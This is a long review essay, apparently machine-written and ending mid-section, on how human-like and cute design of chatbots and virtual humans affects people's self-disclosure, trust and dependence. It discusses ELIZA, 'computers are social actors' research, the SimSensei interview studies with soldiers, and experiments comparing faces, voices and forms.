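# How human-like and cute AI design affects what vulnerable people disclose and believe

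## What human-like and cute design is, and why it might change what people say and believe

Human-like design gives a machine cues that suggest a person, such as a name, a face, a voice, small talk or expressed feelings. Cute design copies the infant features that researchers of animal behaviour call the baby schema: a large head and eyes, a round face, and a small nose and mouth. Both are common in machines that hold conversations. A bank might give its chatbot a first name and an informal greeting, and a clinic might ask new patients to talk to an animated interviewer that nods as they speak. A care home might buy a knee-high robot with a round white face, and a parent might buy a plush toy that answers questions.

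Such features can make a machine easier to use, sometimes for people who would otherwise struggle with it. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) lists better access for children, older adults and people with disabilities among the benefits, and dependency and a greater likelihood that users disclose sensitive information among the risks. Whether disclosure is a risk depends on the setting. A patient who tells a clinic's screening program about his drinking may get treatment, while a teenager who discloses the same thing to a toy company probably gets nothing in return.

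A product's persona is the stable character it presents through its name, look, manner and stated role. A virtual human is an animated on-screen figure that responds to a person with speech, gaze and gesture, like the clinic's interviewer. A companion chatbot is a chatbot that a company makes, or a user adopts, for friendship, emotional support or romance. Self-disclosure is telling another party personal information, and researchers measure how much people disclose, how intimate it is or how honest it is.

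### Cues in the machine, attributions in the user

Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human qualities to a machine. Researchers often fail to distinguish it from the cues that prompt it. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) cite a review of 57 robot studies that found seven definitions of anthropomorphism, some describing the user's mind and others the robot's shape. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) also distinguish design from attribution, and they describe a loop between the two. The cues shape a first impression, the impression affects how the user interprets the machine's behaviour, and the behaviour then confirms or corrects the impression. In their example, a robot with eyes moves away when someone approaches, and one person concludes that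 it is frightened while another concludes that it is being polite.

People can anthropomorphise machines that have hardly any human features, and an overdone imitation of a human can strike them as fake. Axelsson and Shevlin distinguish human-like design from people's tendency to anthropomorphise because the difference affects who is responsible. They hold designers responsible for attributions that follow from aggressive human-like design, and users perhaps for their own idiosyncratic ones. But they make an exception for children and people with cognitive impairments, where the developer may be responsible even if the human-like cues are modest.

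A cue's effect also depends on which other cues accompany it. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a paper on personalised AI agents, describes a taxonomy that sorts chatbot cues into identity (name, gender, self-reference), verbal style (small talk, politeness) and non-verbal signals (typing indicators, delays, emoticons). In experiments, non-verbal signals made a chatbot seem less human on their own, but more human when combined with a name or a chatty style. The same paper reports a 2018 experiment in which Araujo compared a chatbot called Jamie, which used informal language, with one that had a machine-style name and used formal language. People anthropomorphised Jamie more, both consciously and without reflection.

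A name and an avatar are easy to remove, but other human-like cues are harder to find because no designer added them individually. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) includes prosody (the melody of speech) and disfluencies (its hesitations) among the cues that influence whether people attribute human qualities to a system. Karami and colleagues read 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public archive, plus answers they got from older OpenAI models using specially written prompts, and coded 17 kinds of human-like behaviour. Some are obvious, such as "I completely understand", but others appear inside disclaimers. For example, a reply that opens with "As an AI language model, I can understand that" contains both a reminder that it comes from a machine and a claim to understand. A plain text box with no persona is therefore not a neutral baseline, because the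 wording of its replies can still be human-like.

### Vulnerability in the person and in the situation

A vulnerable user is someone whose age, illness, isolation, impairment or circumstances make a machine more likely to mislead or expose them, or make the harm greater if it does. For example, a seven-year-old who thinks a toy keeps secrets is more likely than an adult to be wrong about where the recording goes. An asylum seeker may understand an automated interview well but still have far more to lose from one badly phrased sentence in the transcript.

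The bioethicist Florencia Luna has argued for treating vulnerability as layers that circumstances add and remove, rather than as a fixed label for a group. This view fits conversational machines well. A forty-year-old with a good job and plenty of friends can be a vulnerable user in the weeks after a bereavement, late at night when nobody else is awake, while many eighty-year-olds never become vulnerable users. Designers therefore cannot deal with the problem by asking users' ages.

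### Why people might respond to a machine as to a person

Even a very simple program can start this process, as Joseph Weizenbaum found at MIT in the 1960s with ELIZA. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in detail how the program worked in *ELIZA*, partly to make it seem less magical. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, then used a template to split the sentence up and rearrange the parts into a reply. If a sentence began with "I am", it could reply "How long have you been" followed by the rest of the user's sentence, without processing what the words meant. Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes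 the therapist has a reason for asking, and this assumption makes the patient feel understood.

In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalls that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*, other users also confided in ELIZA and still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained how it worked. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines the ELIZA effect as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify.

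The anecdote also supports a second reading, because the secretary wanted the human out of the room. Perhaps she typed freely because ELIZA seemed to understand her, or perhaps because it could not think less of her. One story cannot settle which, and the difference matters for what follows. Weizenbaum also helped ELIZA by telling first-time users to imagine a problem and play the part of a patient, and he noted how quickly the replies deteriorated when they stopped playing that part.

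Freire and colleagues discuss a claim by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of a speaker behind the words fades quickly with ELIZA but lasts with large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. Freire and colleagues do not accept that the impression is always stable, or that stability would make it correct. Better performance might just make the ELIZA effect stronger.

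In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues turned this sort of observation into a research programme called "computers are social actors". Nass and colleagues proposed that the "social rules and dynamics" of human interaction also apply to computers. Experimenters took a known finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the finding still held. It often did. Reeves and Nass report in *The Media Equation* that people are polite to computers, respond differently to male and female computer voices, and react to a large face on a screen as an intrusion on their personal space.

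Nass and Moon attributed these responses to overlearned habit and argued that anthropomorphism could not explain them. On this view, a person can be polite to a machine, or return a favour to it, without believing it has feelings. A "you are talking to an AI" notice may therefore not change these responses, because it corrects a false belief that a user acting from habit may not hold.

This habit may not be permanent. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the original study and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. She suggests that the effect may occur only with new technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, because they are still new and give richer social cues than desktops did. The argument about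 social cues seems to me the more durable one, since novelty wears off.

 Put more plainly: chatbots will stop being new, but their social cues will not get poorer, so the second argument should outlast the first.

In *On seeing human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain who anthropomorphises most, and when. The first is knowledge. People know best what it is like to be human, and human-looking or human-sounding cues bring that knowledge to mind. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review about children and voice assistants, notes that this knowledge includes both one's own experience and what one has learned about other people. The second factor is the wish to understand and predict. An unpredictable machine is easier to deal with if people assume it has intentions. The third is the wish for company. By extension, a child who has no idea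 how a talking toy works has little other knowledge to keep them from thinking of it as a person, and an isolated person has more reason to think of it that way.

Evidence for the third factor, loneliness, has been mixed. Epley and colleagues reported three studies in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008) in which people who were lonely, or whom the experimenters had made to feel lonely, attributed more human qualities to gadgets, animals or gods. A later replication with a larger sample, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism*, found the link again. Participants who first wrote about someone close to them anthropomorphised less than those who wrote about an acquaintance. If that is right, this part of a person's vulnerability can change within a single session.

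*Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) tested this correlation in 885 Americans, using a plan that reviewers had approved in advance, and found weak to no support for it. *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Chambers, 2024) called the result a non-replication. The study did not repeat the experiments that induced loneliness, and a reviewer worried about the low anthropomorphism scores, which can hide a correlation. Still, it is the largest of these tests, and the claim that chronically lonely people see more humanity in gadgets now looks doubtful.

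Gadgets do not talk back, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. For robots, the findings conflict. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) cites one study in which loneliness raised anthropomorphism and one in which it lowered it. The paper also says that lonely people tend to see social cues as possible threats. A friendly face might therefore attract some lonely users and put others on guard. Lonely people may also turn to a companion chatbot without thinking it human. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* suggests that they may be looking for something emotionally safe, nonjudgmental and always available.

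### The absence of a judge

People shape their answers so that others will think well of them, which psychologists call impression management. They seem to feel less need to do this with a machine. Psychologists have proposed that people might disclose more to a computer because they forget about the audience, become absorbed in the task, feel safe from criticism, or imagine that their answers vanish into the machine. Interview experiments have found that people confide more when they think no human is listening.

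"Private" can mean that nobody knows the user's name, that nobody is listening now, or that nobody will read the conversation later. A chatbot with a login and a stored transcript offers only the second. Users who assume it offers all three are showing overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its reliability or confidentiality warrants. Users may also make the opposite mistake and assume that a company is monitoring and moderating their chats when it is not, according to an analysis by Maeda and Stark that Freire and colleagues describe. Someone in a crisis could make both mistakes at once, believing that no employee will ever read the conversation and that somebody would step in if it became dangerous.

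### Rapport, reciprocity and the baby schema

Rapport is the feeling of being in tune with a conversation partner. In 1990, Linda Tickle-Degnen and Robert Rosenthal broke it down into mutual attention, positivity and coordination. A virtual human can imitate the outward signs of each by looking at the speaker, smiling and nodding at the right moment. If rapport makes people talk to a good interviewer, imitating it may have some of the same effect.

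Reciprocity is a more specific mechanism. People who have just heard something personal feel some pressure to share something similar. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that reciprocity and the sequence of the exchange both affected whether consumers would reveal intimate information through a computer. The article appeared in a journal of consumer research and discussed implications for marketing, so the technique's commercial value was clear early on. A machine has no private life, so its disclosures must be either trivial, such as facts about its hardware, or invented, such as a chatbot's claim to have had a hard week.

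Cute design can put the user in the role of a caregiver. In 1943, Konrad Lorenz proposed that a set of infant features he called the baby schema (a large head, a high forehead, big low-set eyes, round cheeks, and short thick limbs) prompts adults to give care, and that they respond in the same way to young animals and dolls. Lorenz did not discuss confiding in machines, but his idea might extend to it. A user who feels protective towards a small round robot might be unlikely to fear its opinion or suspect it of working for someone else. The same look might also make its advice seem less expert. Experiments are needed to establish whether cuteness has these effects.

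### Why theory does not settle the direction

These mechanisms can conflict. If people treat computers as they treat people, as Reeves and Nass hold, then they should also manage their image in front of computers, and any relief from feeling judged should be brief. A warmer face may build rapport but also make people feel judged again.

The problem is easy to write down. Let *h* be how human-like an agent is, *R* the disclosure that rapport adds, and *J* the disclosure that fear of judgement removes. Relative to a bare form, the net change is

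$$D(h) = R(h) - J(h).$$

Both *R* and *J* probably rise with *h*. The theories predict these directions but not which rises faster, so *D* could rise, fall, or rise and then fall. The result may well depend on the topic, since fear of judgement should matter more when the question is about drug use than when it is about a happy childhood memory. It may also depend on the cue. A little small talk might add warmth without making people feel much more watched, while eyes that follow the speaker could make them feel watched without adding much warmth.

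Experimenters can partly separate the effect of how a system looks from the effect of who people think is judging them. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person operates a system that the experimenters may present as automatic. They can show everyone the same animated figure, but tell half the participants that a computer runs it and the other half that a person does.

The table lists what we would expect from each mechanism. Many entries are inferences, because most of these theories were not about dependence and some were not about machines.

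| Mechanism | Self-disclosure | Belief and trust | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social habit towards computers | More through courtesy, less through impression management | More credence, even without belief in a mind | Unclear |
| Three-factor account | More if the user wants company | More attribution of mind, especially if the machine is poorly understood | Higher if the user lacks other company, though the loneliness evidence is weak |
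| Absence of a judge | More, shrinking as the agent seems more human | Overtrust in confidentiality | Higher if people come to seem the riskier listeners |
| Rapport | More | More trust | Higher with repeated contact |
| Reciprocity | More, and more intimate | Belief that the machine has experiences to share | Higher as exchanges deepen |
| Baby schema | More if the agent seems harmless | More trust in its intentions, perhaps less in its expertise | Higher if the user feels needed |

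The explanation for changes in belief relies on what researchers call social presence, the sense that someone is there. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* treats social presence as the link between human-like cues and trust in health information. It also notes that telling people an AI is speaking does not remove the cues, though it may change how people interpret them.

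### How researchers measure the outcomes

The easiest way to measure disclosure is to ask people how willing they would be to disclose. Participants see a chatbot, or only a picture of one, and rate from one to seven how readily they would tell it about their debts. They haven't disclosed anything at that point, so a design can change the rating without changing what people actually disclose. People may overrate their openness because they risk nothing by answering, or underrate it because rapport only develops during a conversation.

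Transcripts are a better measure of disclosure. Researchers count words or personal statements, or have two or more raters score each answer for intimacy and check that the raters agree. Amount and intimacy are separate, since someone can talk at length about a bus journey and only briefly about their diagnosis. Counts also go up when a chatbot asks more questions, regardless of how it looks. In clinical settings, the usual measure is the number or severity of symptoms that people report.

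Researchers commonly measure belief with questionnaires about trust, or about whether the machine has feelings or intentions. Some of these scales mix different concepts. Phillips and de Visser note that the anthropomorphism part of the widely used Godspeed questionnaire combines items about the human qualities people attribute to a machine with items about its appearance. They also list a scale meant to measure anthropomorphic responses to AI that includes a trust subscale. A study that used this scale to show that anthropomorphism goes with trust would partly be correlating trust with itself.

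Behaviour is harder to fake. In a typical advice task a participant makes an estimate, sees the machine's advice, and may revise:

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who guesses 100, is advised 200 and moves to 150 has a *w* of 0.5. A high *w* shows reliance, which is sensible when the advice is good. To detect overtrust, the experimenter therefore has to make some of the advice wrong and see who still follows it.

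Emotional dependence means needing a system for comfort so much that losing access causes distress or the system displaces other support. Scales measure this with questions about how users feel when the service is down and whether they have stopped calling friends. Hours of use are a poor substitute, since a housebound person may talk to a chatbot all afternoon and still call her sister every evening. The scales rely on self-reports, though, and dependent people do not always recognize their dependence.

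Honesty is the hardest outcome to measure, and studies often assume that people who disclose more are being more honest, because people tend to hide embarrassing things. That assumption is reasonable on average for heavy drinking or suicidal thoughts. It fails when people answer carelessly because nothing seems to depend on their answers, when a claimant gains from reporting more symptoms, and when a child or a person with a cognitive impairment agrees in order to please a friendly interviewer. Rapport could make that last problem worse. To know whether extra disclosures are true, researchers need to check them against other evidence, such as a medical record, a blood test or an event the researchers staged.

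## Interview experiments with virtual humans

Psychologists were comparing computer questionnaires with human interviewers long before virtual humans were available. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) is a meta-analysis (a weighted average of the results of separate studies) of 39 such experiments from 1969 to 1994. Participants were asked for personal or unflattering information, from consumer complaints to criminal records, either by computer or by an older method (a paper form or a face-to-face interview). They disclosed more on the computer by an average of 0.33 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39), but the results varied a lot between studies, and the average was 0.21 without six outliers.

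Much of this effect may have little to do with computers. The computer's advantage was 0.62 over a face-to-face interviewer but only 0.20 over a paper form, so paper probably gives people a good part of the same relief. The advantage was also larger for sensitive questions, such as those about drug use or mental health, than for harmless ones (0.35 against 0.16), and larger for medical and psychiatric patients than for students or other adults. Weisband and Kiesler had predicted the result for patients, reasoning that people whose lives depend on other people's decisions have more to fear from a disclosure. They also allowed for other explanations, such as that patients knew less about computers.

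The effect shrank from 0.63 in studies up to 1982 to a significantly smaller figure in those from 1992 to 1994, and changes in the questions and participants did not fully explain the decline. People may have been learning what computers could do with their answers, although the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew more about computers than other adults did, and an earlier survey had found that computer scientists disclosed even more than other people. Some of the early disclosure may have been accidental, since many of the first programs did not let people go back and change an answer.

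All of these experiments used forms. Weisband and Kiesler ended their paper by wondering how much people would disclose to an animated cartoon character.

### One face, two stories

SimSensei is a virtual human that researchers at the University of Southern California built for mental health screening, with people who avoid ordinary care in mind. It appears on a screen as a woman called Ellie. It starts with easy questions, such as where the person comes from, then asks about symptoms such as poor sleep, and ends with more cheerful questions, such as what the person is most proud of. During the interview it nods, asks for more detail and says things like "I'm sorry to hear that".

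For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist to talk to this figure. They told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the figure and chose its replies with a series of equations. They told the others that a colleague in another room controlled the figure like a puppet, could see and hear them, and would choose what it said from a set of recorded questions and responses. Both groups sat alone and were told that the system preserved their anonymity.

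The experimenters also varied who actually controlled the virtual human. A hidden operator ran it in some sessions and software ran it in the rest, regardless of what participants had been told. In one condition of this two-by-two design, participants believed they were alone with a computer while a person watched them.

After the interview, participants filled in questionnaires. One measured how much they had feared that the interviewer would think badly of them. Another measured impression management indirectly, through their agreement with statements too flattering to be true of most people, such as "I never regret my decisions". In the table below, *F* compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the story had no effect.

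| Average score | Heard "computer" | Heard "human operator" | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 | 18.61 | *F*(1, 130) = 4.90, *p* = 0.03 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | *F*(1, 141) = 3.88, *p* = 0.05 |
| Self-deception | 66.72 | 68.59 | Not significant |
| Usability of the system (0 to 100) | 72.46 | 68.54 | *F*(1, 141) = 3.23, *p* = 0.075 |

People who heard the computer story were less afraid and scored lower on impression management, although the impression-management result sits right on the usual threshold of 0.05. The effects are also modest. The paper gives the effect on fear as *d* = 0.75, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations, but this does not fit its own test. For two groups of similar size,

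$$d \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{F}{df}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{4.90}{130}} \approx 0.39,$$

which is about half the printed figure and close to the 0.37 that the paper gives for impression management.

Whether software or a hidden operator actually ran the figure made no difference to either score. The software made more mistakes than the operators, and people rated it as less usable (67.16 against 73.85), but they were no more afraid of it.

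Neither questionnaire measures what people disclosed in the interview, but a companion paper led by Gale Lucas does. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* describes that paper, which also had 239 recruits and quotes one of the same remarks from a participant, so it is almost certainly a further analysis of the same experiment rather than a replication. An observer rated how willing people were to disclose when the figure asked sensitive questions, such as how close they were to their family, and the researchers analysed video of their faces. People who thought only a computer was involved disclosed more and showed more intense sadness. The sadness result is useful because few people would adjust how sad they look to suit an experimenter's hypothesis.

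Everyone in the experiment talked to the same face, with the same voice, nods and sympathetic phrases. The story they were told changed only whether they thought a stranger was watching. The experiment therefore shows that people are less guarded when they believe no human is listening, but it cannot show that a human-like figure makes them less guarded, because no one talked to a different kind of interviewer.

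Publicity for the work has often been less careful than the researchers. USC Today, the university's news site, presented the study as the first evidence that virtual humans can make patients more willing to disclose, and the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* describes it in much the same way. Gratch and colleagues point out that nobody had directly compared virtual humans with ordinary computer forms, and that a virtual human might well provoke more impression management than a form does.

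Remarks that participants volunteered support the idea that people open up to a listener who will not judge them. One who had been told that a person was operating the virtual human complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." One who had been told it was run by a computer said they had shared so much because a human would have been judgmental. Another was glad that "someone" had listened without judging. Using that word for a computer suggests that the figure gave this person more than an absence of people. A listener who does not judge should matter most to people who strongly fear judgement. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants’ verbal self-disclosure* fits that expectation, as it found that socially anxious people disclosed more to virtual humans than to real interviewers.

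### The participants who did not believe the story

Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people but excluded 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had found out which story the participant had heard. They also excluded everyone who, after the interview, answered incorrectly when asked whether a computer or a human had controlled the figure. This left 154 people, which implies that about 64 answered incorrectly, or three in ten of those left after the first exclusion. The software failed in nine more sessions, and the degrees of freedom in the tests match a final sample of 145.

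Excluding these people is reasonable, since an experiment on the effect of a belief reveals little about people who never held it. But participants answered the question after the interview, which may have influenced their answers. Someone who heard the computer story but felt watched anyway might have concluded that a person was behind the figure. Excluding this participant would remove a high fear score from the computer group. Someone who heard the operator story but felt at ease might have decided that the figure was only a computer, and excluding them would remove a low score from the operator group. Both exclusions would widen the gap between the groups.

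The exclusions could also have narrowed the gap if people failed the check for other reasons, such as not listening to the introduction. Analyzing everyone by the story they heard would have kept the benefit of random assignment. The *p*-values were 0.03 and 0.05, so this analysis might have changed the conclusion.

That analysis would also be more useful to a clinic, which can control what it tells patients but not what they believe. If three in ten patients ignore or doubt the clinic's statement that nobody is listening, the average benefit will probably be smaller than the benefit among those who accept it.

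### Soldiers' symptoms, on a form and aloud

A later study did compare the virtual human with a form. American soldiers returning from deployment fill in the Post-Deployment Health Assessment, which goes into their military record, and many fear they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms. In earlier research by Warner and colleagues, soldiers who filled in the form anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official results showed. These soldiers had volunteered, though, so they may have differed from the rest.

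Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. The soldiers answered questions about three core symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (unwanted memories, avoidance, and being constantly on edge) on the official form, on an anonymised version on a computer, and aloud to the SimSensei figure. They talked to the figure alone in a room, and the researchers promised that the recordings would stay within the team. Two coders classified each spoken answer as a yes or a no and agreed every time. A second study, of 132 serving soldiers and veterans, used only the anonymised form and the figure.

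| Symptoms reported, out of 3 | National Guard (24 analysed) | Soldiers and veterans (126 analysed) |
|---|---|---|
| Official form | 0.25 | Not used |
| Anonymised form | 0.33 | 1.05 |
| Virtual human | 0.79 | 1.21 |

The differences in the National Guard sample are based on a small number of answers. Out of a possible 72 yeses, participants gave 6 on the official form, 8 on the anonymised form and 19 to the virtual human. They gave significantly more to the virtual human than on either the official form (*p* = 0.01) or the anonymised form (*p* = 0.04). The two forms hardly differed from each other, which is surprising after Warner's result, but a sample of 24 people is too small to conclude much from that.

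The figure also asked easier questions. On the official form, soldiers reported whether an experience that was "so frightening, horrible, or upsetting" had left them constantly on guard or easily startled in the past month. The figure asked them to describe any recent times when they had felt "jumpy or easily startled". Many people have felt jumpy recently, and asking someone to describe such times implies that there were some.

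In the second study, Lucas and colleagues removed this problem by using the figure's wording on the form. The gap between the anonymised form and the figure fell from 0.46 symptoms to 0.16 and was no longer significant (*t*(125) = 1.76, *p* = 0.08). The samples also differed, so the wording may not explain all of the fall. The two methods still weren't equivalent, because people ticked a box on the form but talked freely to the figure, and a coder then decided what counted as a yes. Lucas and colleagues accept that open questions alone might encourage disclosure.

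Everyone also completed the anonymised form before speaking to the figure. Somebody who answers no to a question about bad dreams may have remembered one by the time they hear the question again. Lucas and colleagues reply that some of the National Guard soldiers completed the official form last, and that the figure's advantage was still largest over that form. This is a fair defence of the comparison with the official form, but they concede that it does not apply to the comparison with the anonymised one. The latter is the comparison that matters for human-like design, because the official form differs from the figure in its consequences for a soldier's career as well as in having no face.

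Lucas and colleagues suggest, based partly on a subgroup result, that the figure could detect people whom ordinary questionnaires miss. Among participants who scored below the median on a longer checklist of PTSD symptoms, the average rose from 0.17 on the form to 0.53 with the figure (*p* < 0.001), while among those above the median it barely changed, from 1.95 to 1.92. The figure might detect such people, but regression to the mean could produce part of this pattern. Some people score low on a questionnaire because of how they happened to read or answer it that day, and they will tend to report more symptoms when assessed by a different method. Regression would also lower the average among high scorers, so it could explain the difference between the two halves but not the small overall increase.

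No clinician examined the participants, so nobody knows how many of the extra yes answers were true. Yes answers increased in both studies, and soldiers have obvious reasons to hide symptoms, which both count in favour of the virtual human. Still, the evidence that it worked better than an anonymous form is weak.

According to the paper's ethics statement, the research involved no vulnerable populations. That is hard to accept if vulnerability comes in layers, as Luna argues, because the participants were just back from a war and their jobs may have depended on what they admitted.

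### When a face makes people more guarded

Other researchers have tested human-like design more directly by keeping the questions the same and changing the interviewer's form. In the 1990s Lee Sproull and colleagues gave people a career-counselling interview on a computer, either as text or through a talking face with a stern or pleasant expression. The results were what Reeves and Nass would predict. According to Weisband and Kiesler, people revealed less to the face than to the text and rated it less favourably. *Social Presence in Web Surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2001) adds that people felt less relaxed and less confident with a face, and presented themselves in a more positive light.

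An agent's conversational skill may affect people's answers more than its face does. Researchers compared several conversational agents with a face-to-face interview and an online survey. The agents that were better at conversation drew more socially desirable answers to sensitive questions, while giving an agent a body had a weaker effect. Removing a chatbot's face and making its replies more fluent might therefore make users more guarded.

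Pickard and Roster (2020) randomly assigned 158 students to be interviewed by a recorded voice with no face, a human-like figure on a screen, or a person. All three asked open-ended questions on sensitive matters. Trained judges and the students themselves rated how much the students disclosed. Students disclosed significantly more to the faceless voice than to the two interviewers with faces taken together, while disclosure to the human-like figure and to the person did not differ significantly. Pickard and Roster concluded that the mere presence of a human face can inhibit disclosure.

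The experiment had about 50 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between the figure and the person. In an earlier study, Pickard found that people felt more comfortable disclosing to an automated figure than to its human counterpart. People may therefore feel more at ease with a figure without telling it more.

This result conflicts with the soldiers' study, in which the figure did better than a form. Pickard and Roster have the stronger design for testing the effect of a face. Each student met only one interviewer, so the order of the interviews could not matter, and every interviewer invited open answers, so the format did not favour the figure. But their participants were students at one university, who probably had less to hide than a soldier with nightmares. A figure that builds rapport might help a frightened patient more than it helps a student.

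A human voice seems to reduce disclosure less than a face does. *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* describes a laboratory experiment in which 235 people heard the same human interviewer's voice in every condition, whether the interviewer was face to face, heard as a voice alone, or represented by one of two animated faces, one of which moved more than the other. Answers to ten questions differed between the voice alone and the interviewer in person, and people generally disclosed more to the voice. Physical distance from a real interviewer does not increase disclosure in the same way. People disclose about as much sensitive information over live video as they do in person, and less than in a web survey.

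Some cues are probably too weak to matter. Tourangeau and colleagues ran a web survey with 3,047 people and varied whether the pages showed a male researcher, a female researcher or just the study's logo. They also varied whether the program used the respondent's name and referred back to earlier answers. Respondents made an average of 3.27 out of seven possible embarrassing admissions, such as drug use, heavy drinking and not voting, when they saw the logo, 3.21 with the man's picture and 3.31 with the woman's. Personalizing the survey made no difference to this total either. With a sample this large, the researchers should have detected even a small effect, although only about 20% of those invited completed the survey.

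They suggest that the results may differ from those in laboratories because students in a laboratory know they are in an experiment and may look for clues about its purpose, while someone answering a survey at home has other things on their mind. A photograph is also a much weaker cue than a face that talks and nods. Later experiments have varied chatbots' pictures and styles in more detail.

The effect of a face may also change over several meetings. Gratch and colleagues cite a 2013 dissertation by Laura Vardoulakis, in which patients who used a virtual human over time gave increasingly socially desirable answers, while those who used a text system gave less socially desirable ones. If other researchers confirm this, single-interview studies will overstate how well virtual humans would work in long-term care. *How does a virtual human earn your trust?* (2022) also notes that it is unclear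 which attributes of virtual humans make people more willing to disclose.

### Interviewers that run on language models

SimSensei could only choose from a library of prepared questions and responses. A language model can write a follow-up question about anything the person says, which should make it a better conversationalist. If conversational skill makes people more careful about how they come across, language models could lose some of the advantage that computers have over human interviewers. But they could also elicit more disclosure by building more rapport or asking better questions.

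The evidence so far is mostly indirect. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes an AI interviewer that telephoned people in two waves of a survey and asked about personal finances, crime and violence. Most respondents said afterwards that they were at least as comfortable with it as with a human interviewer, but nobody in the first wave and only six people in the second said they were more comfortable with the AI. Pickard's two studies also suggest that comfort is a poor guide to disclosure. Other recent work looks at different outcomes. *Talking Surveys* (2025) examines how photorealistic on-screen interviewers affect response quality, engagement and satisfaction, and *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) examines behaviour, breakdowns and trust.

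*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people told a chatbot more about themselves, and found it more supportive, when they believed it was a person. This result contradicts that of Gratch and colleagues, and the difference needs explaining because both experiments changed what people believed about who they were talking to.

The results may differ because the human played a different role in each experiment. In the SimSensei experiment, the human was a stranger in another room who watched through a screen and picked recorded lines. She could judge participants but offer them little in return. In the chatbot experiment, the human was supposed to be the conversation partner, whose sympathy participants might value. If this explanation is right, people avoid human observers when they expect to be assessed but prefer human listeners when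 they want support. A good test would vary both the agent's form and what participants are told about who is listening, in a screening interview and in a supportive chat, and would analyse everyone who took part.

### When somebody is listening after all

The relief that Gratch and colleagues measured does not depend on participants actually having privacy. Participants who were told that a computer ran the virtual human, when a hidden operator did, showed no sign of being more guarded than those who were told the same thing truthfully. The researchers explained the deception to them afterwards, but a company that gives its users the same false impression may never correct it.

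Cameras recorded the sessions, so even the participants who really were alone with the software would eventually have an audience. Gratch and colleagues describe an older survey technique in which someone also sees the answers later. The interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes down the answer and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will eventually open the envelope.

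People may therefore be more guarded when someone is present to judge them than when someone will read their answers later. This is useful in a clinic, because a doctor can read the answers and arrange treatment. In other settings, an employer, a court, or a buyer of chat histories may read the answers later and use them against the person.

Weisband and Kiesler warned in 1996 that if people let down their guard because of an illusion of privacy, the world has found "an easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information". They doubted that the usual consent warnings would be enough, since even computer scientists, who should know the risks, disclosed more on a computer than other people did.

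The soldiers' study leaves this question open for the military. The soldiers understood that their answers to the figure would stay out of their records, and nobody tested what they would say if the answers were included. If an army used the figure for official screening and told soldiers that their answers would go on file, the extra disclosure might disappear. If it let them think the conversation was private, they would give up information they had withheld from the official form for a reason.

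One possible safeguard is to let people edit their answers after the interview. *Disclose with Care* (2026) warns that interview chatbots can lead people to give more sensitive or identifying detail than a question needs, and that human-like behaviour may make this worse. The paper presents a chatbot that lets people revise their answers afterwards, either on their own or with an AI's help. Someone who said too much can then remove a name or a diagnosis. This protects them only if they know who will read the transcript when they edit it, and if the operator deletes what they remove.

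## Experiments on how a chatbot's appearance and style affect disclosure

Students in Pickard and Roster's study confided less in interviewers with faces than in a voice alone, but most chatbots have no moving face, only a small picture beside the text, usually a name, and a writing style. These features are easy to change, so researchers can ask different groups the same questions and vary only the picture or only the wording.

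### Pictures

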